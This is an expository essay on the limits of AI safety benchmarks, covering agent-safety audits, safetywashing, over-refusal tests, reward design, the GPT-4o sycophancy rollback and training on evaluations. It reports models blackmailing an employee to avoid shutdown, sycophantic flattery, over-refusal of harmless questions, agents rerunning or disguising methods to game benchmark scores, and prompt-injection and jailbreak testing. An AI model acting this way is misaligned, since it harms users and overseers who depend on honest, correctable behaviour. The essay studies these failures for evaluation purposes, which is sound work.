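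The best evidence for the defenders comes from lending, where US companies have tested for discrimination for much longer. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) is based on interviews with people who do this work. Regulators had never prescribed an exact test, but their expectations had created "a floor of practice" across the industry. Many interviewees said that when a model had unequal effects, their firms looked for another that performed about as well with a smaller gap. Most firms removed one input at a time and retrained the model, but a few built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those within 1% or 2% of the best performance.

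Here firms respond to a bad fairness number by searching for a better model, which New York's law doesn't require. The evidence is people's descriptions of their own work, so it can't establish how much borrowers gained. A firm that picks the fairest of thousands of models is also choosing partly for luck, like the hospital that bought the best of 20 chatbots, so it should expect a wider fairness gap among next year's applicants than it measured in the search.

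## Do safety benchmark scores track safety?

A company choosing a model to run its AI agents may compare candidates on a single safety benchmark. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues tested whether one benchmark could replace another for this purpose. Their audit covered four agent-safety benchmarks and up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

R-Judge tests whether a model can identify unsafe behavior in records of what agents did. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows malicious instructions planted in the material its tools return. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks when asked. Only five models had AgentDojo results, so most of the comparisons use the other three benchmarks.

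### A good score for always answering "unsafe"

A program that labeled every R-Judge record "unsafe" would score 0.690 on F1, the benchmark's main measure. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower.

F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the records a model calls unsafe that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of the unsafe records that the model catches. The formula is

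F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A program that labels every record unsafe catches all the unsafe ones, so its recall is 1. Its precision is p, the share of all records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). R-Judge has 301 unsafe records out of 571, so p is 0.527 and F1 is 0.690. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the same program would score 0.947.

F1 gives no direct credit for labelling a safe record as safe. Balanced accuracy does, because it averages recall with specificity, the share of safe records that the model labels safe. The program has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it gets 0.5. A model that labels records "unsafe" at random with probability q also gets 0.5, whatever q is, because its recall is q and its specificity is 1 − q.

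The choice of measure also matters for real models. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but only about 55% of the unsafe ones. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B labelled nearly everything unsafe and recognised only 4% of the safe records. The published figures imply an F1 of about 0.70 for both models, but balanced accuracy was 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama. A company that used the Llama model to monitor its agents would get an alarm for almost everything they did.

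Wang and colleagues say that all five models below the 0.690 line can tell safe records from unsafe ones. This is doubtful for Claude 3 Haiku, whose balanced accuracy of 0.51 is within sampling error of guessing. GPT-4.1-nano, at 0.59, is a clearer example of a model that had some ability to tell them apart but still scored below a program that had none.

Balanced accuracy also contains a value judgement, because it weights recall and specificity equally. But a hospital might accept many false alarms to avoid missing one overdose. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the number of correct and incorrect answers for safe and unsafe records, which lets readers apply their own weights.

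### Three benchmarks, three rankings

Eighteen models had results on all three of the main benchmarks, which ranked them quite differently. In this table, 1 is the safest possible score, and the model's rank is in brackets.

| Model | R-Judge (safe records recognised) | InjecAgent (planted instructions resisted) | AgentHarm (harmful tasks not carried out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
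| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |

These benchmarks test different behaviours, so their disagreement doesn't mean that any of them is wrong. But a company could pick the best or the worst of 18 models depending on which benchmark it used.

Llama may rank first on AgentHarm partly because it is less capable. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Lee and colleagues had the same worry about chemistry requests. Llama's InjecAgent results are slight evidence of this problem, since it gave usable output on only 116 of 300 items. Its score of 0.32 covers only those items. The score would be 0.74 if the unusable outputs counted as safe and 0.12 if they counted as successful attacks.

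Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (+0.02) between performance on AgentHarm and the ability to recognise safe records in R-Judge. Earlier in the audit, with only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. This was plausible because an overcautious model might both refuse harmful tasks and see danger where there is none. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

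The correlation between recognising safe records and general knowledge also fell, from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. Eighteen models are still too few to rule out a trade-off, because leaving out one developer's models shifts the 18-model correlation from +0.02 to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

The audit also compared the safety scores with outside checks, but these are proxies too. One check used fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Another used harmful requests with standard jailbreak wording, meant to trick a model out of refusing. AgentHarm scores correlated fairly strongly with the jailbreak results (0.72 after controlling for general knowledge), though both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. None of the three benchmarks clearly predicted the blackmail results, but with about 20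 models the audit could easily have missed a moderate link. Each model ran only once on each benchmark, and developers have since released much stronger models.

### Do safety scores just measure ability?

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues studied this in *Safetywashing* (2024), using 26 chat models and 12 capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmark scores on a common scale and calculated the weighted sum on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This sum captured about 71% of the variation between models, so they used it as each model's overall capability score. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

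| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Matches people's moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists trick wording | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's opinion | −0.67 |
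| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as progress on safety. A company could train a larger model, see its ETHICS score rise and announce a more ethical product without having worked on the model's ethics.

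A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more may really repeat fewer myths, and its users benefit whatever the reason. The correlation only weakens the claim that the developer did something for safety beyond making the model more capable. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that scored models at random would have one. The growth in ability that raised the TruthfulQA scores also gave models more knowledge useful for weapons, so the total risk could rise while half of the scores improved.

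Sometimes a safety score correlates with accuracy because of its formula. The Brier score, a common measure of how well calibrated a model's confidence is, averages the squared gap between the model's stated probabilities and the outcomes. Across chat models, it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it also depends on how often the model is right. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two methods of calibrating the same model, but it is a poor way to compare the calibration of different models.

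Later work supports the general finding, with some complications. In 2026, Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with each other. Their main results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so the findings don't depend only on the older models Ren and colleagues studied.

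Greater capability can also lower a model's safety score even if its values are no worse. In one part of the DecodingTrust benchmark, the model predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 from a description of their race, sex, age and education, and is penalised for differences between groups. Desai and colleagues found that models with more knowledge tended to do worse on this test, perhaps because they knew more about real income inequality.

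But capability doesn't fully determine safety scores. When Wang and colleagues extended two of their outside checks to about 40 models, those with similar knowledge scores often had very different safety scores. Among the more capable models, the share of decisions without blackmail or leaks ranged from 1% to 100%. A buyer who wants a capable model can therefore still choose a safer one, at least as this test measures safety.

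### Refusing too much

A refusal rate is even easier to push up than F1. A model that refuses everything gets 100% on any set of harmful requests, but is useless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe questions for contrast. For example, it pairs "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, with killing a person.

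Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. When asked where to buy a can of coke, it warned the user about illegal substances. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the safe questions but also answered the most dangerous unsafe ones. GPT-4 did better than either, fully refusing 6% of the safe questions and all but one of the unsafe ones. A test with only unsafe questions would have missed most of Llama 2's problems.

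Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. They had a language model write harmful prompts and then rewrite them as harmless ones that other models might still refuse. Three more models voted on whether each new prompt was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including about 1,000 hard ones that several leading models had refused. Across 32 models, refusal rates on these hard safe prompts and on 600 harmful prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89. The models that looked safest were mostly those that also refused more safe prompts.

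Refusal rates on the hard prompts are weak evidence of how often ordinary users are refused, because Cui and colleagues chose prompts that had already been refused. The labels on these prompts may also be less reliable. The researchers estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote could still be harmful. Models are more likely to refuse harmful prompts, so selecting refused prompts would raise that share unless someone checked them again. Some prompts are also hard to label. In one standard example of a harmless request, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, but a shoplifter could send the same message.

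XSTest, the older test, has become too easy for newer models. By 2024, Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of its safe questions. In the 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, every model refused at least 83% of the unsafe questions, and only two refused more than 15% of the safe ones. Test makers have responded with harder tests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds new types of question, for a total of 580 prompts, and a second test in which the model has to take account of a longer conversation.

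The trade-off still exists. Anthropic reports that on tests of coding requests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. Results can also differ greatly between subjects. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless prompts about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI saw it refuse nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Both findings can be right, but neither alone is enough to judge how well the model would serve both a biologist and a counsellor.

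Some of these refusals come from separate programs that screen requests to the model. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's screening programs deliberately leave a wide safety margin and will block some harmless uses. Screening also complicates capability tests, because an older model could answer questions that were blocked for Fable 5. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

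### Safe answers that aren't refusals

Training methods have also changed what a refusal rate measures. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI stopped training its models simply to comply or refuse. Under the old approach, whether a model refused depended heavily on how a request sounded. OpenAI's o3 gave full details when a user asked for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound at a distance, but it refused when the researchers asked for the same information in a slightly more suspicious tone.

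The newer method, used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. Each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is one multiplied by the other. For example, a bare refusal that scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness earns 0.2. A safe overview with a helpfulness of 0.7 earns 0.7, and a complete set of dangerous instructions earns 0. This rewards the model for finding something useful it can safely say. However, a very helpful answer with a minor violation might score 0.5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and would then earn 0.5, more than the bare refusal. The method therefore relies on graders scoring borderline answers well.

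Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with each method, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts drawn from real ChatGPT use. The new method made answers safer when a request could have either a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe for other requests. It also made the model more helpful and its remaining failures less severe. OpenAI wrote both the safety policy and the grading instructions, so the result shows that the model better followed OpenAI's idea of safety, which others may not fully share.

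*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that likewise moves from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. When models are trained this way, a falling refusal rate may mean more harmful answers or better safe ones. This may partly explain why GPT-6-Luna refused fewer than half of Lee and colleagues' chemistry requests yet rarely gave a harmful answer. Studies also define refusal differently. Röttger and colleagues count a reply that only suggests an alternative as a full refusal, whereas the program in *Narration-of-Thought* counted replies that steered users towards support as engaging with the request. Evaluators can avoid much of this confusion by measuring how often models give harmful answers to harmful requests and unhelpful answers to harmless ones.

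### What 210 benchmarks leave out

Both of those rates cover only the harms that someone thought to test. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks, such as offensive language or a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new forms of a risk that researchers already expect, and only two test for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. Only 34% list the risks they leave out.

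The format also limits what a test can find. In 68% of the benchmarks, each test consists of one message and the model's reply. A chatbot that gradually encourages someone's delusions over several weeks could pass all of these tests. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative, but the gaps are too large for a few coding mistakes to explain.

### Does severity times likelihood help?

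Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to calculate risk as safety engineers do, by multiplying the severity of a harm by its likelihood. A benchmark's failure rate is only part of that likelihood because it leaves out how often people make the request.

Accounting for how often users make each kind of request can considerably change how safe a model looks. GPT-4 Turbo refused 65% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 68% of those involving violence or extremism, so it looks about equally safe on both. But in WildChat, a collection of about a million real user requests, 5.93% involved sexual content and 0.79% involved violence or extremism. Multiplying each figure by the share of benchmark requests the model didn't refuse gives about one failure per 50 requests of any kind for sexual content, and one per 400 for violence or extremism. This assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's,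 and WildChat's users may not be typical, but an eightfold difference is probably large enough to be worth knowing about.

Severity is harder to add. As an illustration, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations might cost a chatbot company with 1,000 daily users:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Requests per year | 3.65 million |
| Share that are relevant jailbreak attempts | 1% |
| Share of those that succeed | 0.6% |
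| Share of violations that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% |
| Typical damages | $31,591 |

These factors multiply to about $14,000 a year, rounded to $10,000. Most are rough stand-ins. The 1% covers jailbreak attempts of every kind, because nobody knows how many concern copyright. The 0.2% is the number of all federal copyright lawsuits divided by an estimate of the number of online takedown notices, few of which are likely to involve chatbots. If each of the five factors were three times too high, the result would be 243 times too high.

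The damages figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Past awards mostly ranged from $345 to $2.9 million, which would put the annual cost between about $150 and $1.3 million. The $31,591 is a middle value on a logarithmic scale, but an expected cost should be calculated from the ordinary average, which rare, enormous awards pull up. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the average is about 13 times higher and the expected annual cost is nearly $180,000. Yu and colleagues chose the middle value to describe typical conditions, and they present the whole calculation as an illustration. But a reader who saw only "$10,000 a year" would not know how much it depended on that choice.

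The result also measures the company's legal bill, which is itself a proxy for harm. If the chatbot copies a book whose author can't afford a lawyer, the author is harmed but the bill doesn't go up.

In their trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol had an estimated "burden" of potential harm about 14 times that of Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yet 12.5% of each model's replies fell below the "Good" standard. The difference in burden seems to come mainly from the number of users, since the calculation gave ChatGPT a 59% share of use and Claude 3%. The burden figure would help a regulator decide where to look first, but it would badly mislead a parent choosing a chatbot.

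Some researchers reject this kind of calculation for AI, arguing that failures arise from complicated interactions between people, institutions and software. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation are complicated too, and that engineers there use such estimates to find the largest risks, then add safety margins. This is a fair defence of the method as a way to organise what people know. In the copyright example, the calculation would help a company see that it should study damages before spending money to measure the jailbreak rate more precisely.

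Multiplying severity by likelihood adds information when someone has measured the extra factors, as with the requests in WildChat, and when readers can see each factor separately. When the factors are guesses, a single total in dollars looks more precise than the failure rate it is based on. The total also leaves out any harm that has no benchmark, so a chatbot that passed only single-message tests would appear to carry no risk from long conversations.

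## What happens when a model is trained on the evaluation?

Researchers usually write a safety test to measure models that already exist. Once developers want better results, the test starts to shape the next model. Its questions may get into the training data by accident, developers may keep whichever version scores best, or they may use the score as the reward in training. The score will probably rise in each case. The model's behaviour may or may not improve with it, and there are clear examples of both from 2025 and 2026.

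### How a test gets into a model

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks are published with their answers. Researchers call it contamination when test items, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. Suppose a model would score 70% on a test without contamination, but 20% of the items were in its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 76% (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100), and no one can tell from the score alone that six of those points came from memory.

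Ulurmak and Kurban cite several reviews that warn that contamination can make models look better at handling new cases than they are, unless test makers protect or update their questions. LiveBench, for example, takes its questions from recent sources. This is probably easier for current affairs than for ethics, where a newly written story about a lie may still resemble hundreds of published ones.

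Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on its questions. A team that tries ten training recipes and keeps the one with the best score has used the test to choose its model, and it will do so again for the next version. Even repeating the same recipe can raise the reported score, because the best of ten runs will score above their average by luck alone. A reader who sees only the best score can't tell how many attempts the team made.

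Using the score as a reward is the most direct route, because the training algorithm then changes the model specifically to raise it.

### Rubrics as rewards

To train a model with a rubric, developers need a list of criteria for each prompt, each worth a set number of points. The model generates several answers, and a second model, the grader, marks which criteria each answer meets. The reward is the points earned divided by the points available. The training algorithm then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, and this repeats over many thousands of prompts. A checklist reward works the same way, typically with yes-or-no questions that count equally.

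Suppose a user asks whether to tell an elderly father that his illness is terminal. The rubric gives three points for considering what the father would want to know, two for suggesting a talk with his doctor, two for not inventing medical facts and one for acknowledging the user's distress. The model writes four answers, which earn 7, 5, 4 and 4 points out of 8. The average reward is 0.625, so training favours the first answer, which earned 0.875. But that answer may have earned the three points for considering the father's wishes with the sentence "It's important to think about what your father would want", and then advised the user to hide the diagnosis without considering those wishes any further. If the sentence reliably earns three points, the model will learn to include it whatever advice it gives.

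A rubric still has advantages over a single grade for the whole answer. It can reward a partly good answer to a question with no agreed solution, and developers can see which criteria account for an improvement. OpenAI got good results training GPT-5 with a reward that closely resembles a rubric, safety multiplied by helpfulness.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) had worse results with single grades. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models and report concerning behaviour. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, then tried a yes-or-no reward on models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

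Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario worked better. The comparison may help the judge notice that one report has evidence and the other only sounds alarming. Rosu and Wang also had to include models with nothing to find, to keep false alarms rare. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the more powerful Opus 4.6. Comparison doesn't remove every bias, though, such as a judge's consistent preference for confident writing.

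The wording of a rubric also matters more in training than in testing. Lenient criteria in a test mainly make the scores hard to interpret, as with the rewritten rubrics for MoReBench. But a model trained on a rubric that gives nearly every answer close to full marks can learn little about the difference between good and mediocre answers. A stricter rubric may teach it to imitate the opinions of whoever wrote the criteria.

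### When users' approval became a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first notice about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting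 sycophancy.

A useful extra signal can favor flattery if it is given too much weight. In a made-up example, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings have 20% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If they have 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering answer wins once the ratings have more than a third of the weight, even though the scores on each signal stay the same.

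Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release specifically tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers at OpenAI said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on their unease, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was "the wrong call".

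The user trial was a weaker check than it must have seemed. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well in a trial that measures approval, so the good result added little to what the training had already shown.

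OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, so the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. It also changed its approval process so that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even when user trials look good. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations with each update.

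These changes address the failure fairly directly, but it's hard to know how much the testers' unease should have counted. They were mostly worried about tone and style, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers have felt the same about updates that turned out well. Their unease is a poor warning if they feel it before every launch. The new sycophancy tests can also become targets, since developers will now have a reason to train models to pass them. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

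### Teaching the answer or the reasons

Anthropic has tested more directly what a model learns when developers train it on cases like those in a safety test. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reads in a company's emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the employee cancelled the shutdown.

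In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude did this and how to stop it. They think the main cause was that its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas these dilemmas let the model act using tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model may have fallen back on what it had learned from stories about AI. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

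The researchers mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the dilemmas, so contamination couldn't affect the results. They trained the models on different sets of examples and measured how often each one misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average for Sonnet 4. The amount of training text is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

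| Training examples | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The improvement in the second row is surprisingly small. Every training example showed an AI turning down a temptation much like those in the test, yet the model still gave in more than two-thirds as often as before. The researchers got the better examples in the third row by telling the model that wrote them to think carefully about ethics and honesty, then removing this instruction before training. The AI did the right thing in both sets of examples, but it was more likely to explain why in the better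 set.

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma, not the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Training on these examples reduced misbehaviour as much as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a long document about how the company wants Claude to think and behave. Without that final rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

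Anthropic then compared the models on a broader set of automated audits. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, even with 85 million tokens, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on such cases. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

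This may be because a model could draw many different lessons from an example of good behaviour. A model that sees an AI decline to blackmail someone could learn to respect people's privacy, or only to leave emails about affairs alone. Including the AI's reasons narrows the possibilities. But the rewritten answers may also have been clearer, more detailed or more consistent than the originals, so the experiment doesn't prove that the reasons caused the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

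The researchers also tried many variants of the training data, which they describe as one of the most important parts of the work, and this search selected to some extent for good results on the dilemma tests. The 1% figure comes from a method that did well in that search, so it may make the method look slightly better than it is, even though the advice examples look nothing like the test. The broader audits are more convincing here, though they also come from Anthropic. Models often recognise that they are being tested, which weakens any inference from such scores to their behaviour elsewhere.

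In another set of experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations with users. A large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted through further reinforcement learning. These models had a different starting point, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table. A model that resorts to blackmail at that rate is still far from safe. The models also continued to give different answers when asked what "Claude" believed and what they themselves believed.

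Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was more pessimistic about alignment training, which is meant to give models good values and behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that this training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and organisations and have tried to cover up forbidden actions.

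Lindsey was explaining a team's research priorities, so the note doesn't include an experiment to compare with the 2026 results. Both can be right. Kutasov and colleagues showed that one kind of training carries over further than another, as far as Anthropic's own audits can measure. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish that it carries over far enough for a model that works on its own for hours in untested situations. They also warn that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

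### Raising the scores on purpose

Deliberately optimising safety scores can nevertheless improve behaviour beyond the tests. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception, sycophancy and privacy violations, in small open models. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and saw the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It kept trying for up to 48 hours, while four other agents worked on the same failure and shared their results.

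For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these percentages across benchmarks, which is found by multiplying them together and taking a root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore couldn't ignore a benchmark that was hard to improve.

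The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For deception, the agents averaged 85% over several runs, while proposals from six experienced human researchers averaged 20%. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents' best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one, so the averages exaggerate the difference. The humans also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and therefore partly luck, as Chen and colleagues point out.

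### How the researchers checked the gains

The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor read their code to make sure they hadn't trained on benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. Because this made the held-out benchmark part of the selection, they used Petri, an automated auditor, as the final test. Petri generates new scenarios and holds conversations with a model over several turns. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every audit, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

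The audits suggest a smaller improvement in deception than the benchmarks do. Petri's judge scores a model from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The untrained model scored 7.5 for deception and the model trained with the winning method scored 5.7, which closes about 28% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. On the benchmarks, the agents had closed more than 80% of the gap. For prompt injection, in which a model follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it is given, the audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the gap. Petri deliberately provokes bad behaviour and the judge scores the worst moment in a conversation, so the less favourable audit results aren't surprising. But anyone who saw only the benchmark figures would think the agents had nearly eliminated deception.

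Methods near the middle of the agents' ranking achieved most of the improvement in the audits. On deception, one such method scored 5.4, no worse than the winner. On prompt injection, the middle method accounted for 6.2 of the 6.6 points gained. This resembles the overoptimisation curve, in which a proxy keeps rising after the value it stands for has stopped rising. However, Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, and they leave open whether the gains stop or just become too small to measure.

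They also tested what happens when agents optimise a single benchmark. For prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents were working on. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but on average their winning methods made almost no difference on the other tests.

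Some of those methods scored well by refusing more. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed an over-refusal check closed an average of 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed. In the worst cases, models answered only 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, the search would have favoured such models. These results support using several benchmarks together and setting a limit on over-refusal, though the agents' success in the main experiment doesn't guarantee that three to five benchmarks will always be enough.

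The check on general ability was much looser. It tested knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions, but a method could pass as long as no score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods' scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but ten out of ten probably isn't, so the methods seem to have weakened general ability without ruining it.

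A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent reran the same method, hoping for a better score. One agent accurately called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Other agents imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and the researchers reported none of them. The agents often wrote down what they were doing, so the monitor might miss cheating that was better hidden.

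In a further experiment, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent was trying to raise the audit score itself, so Petri was no longer a separate check. Another kind of test would be needed to show that the two models behave almost equally well.

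All of this concerns failures that somebody already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because a benchmark could show whether a fix had worked, and the fixes often did. They accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. For a failure with no benchmark, the agents would have no score to raise, and the researchers would have no easy way to catch the agents' mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI agents take over alignment research more generally, they could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that a dangerous model is safe, even without trying to deceive anyone.

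### Fixed rules or judgement?

Developers increasingly try to address these problems by teaching models values and judgement as well as rules. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. It plays a large part in training, although Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. One practical reason for this approach, according to Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), is that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of conversations a day.

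OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. The document still has firm limits that users can't override.

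Rules have the same weakness as other proxies. A rule against stating the lethal dose of a drug is meant to prevent harm, but it applies equally to a nurse checking a prescription and a person at risk of suicide. Rules can also become outdated. An earlier Model Spec had a rule that models should show their working before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learn to do this without being told.

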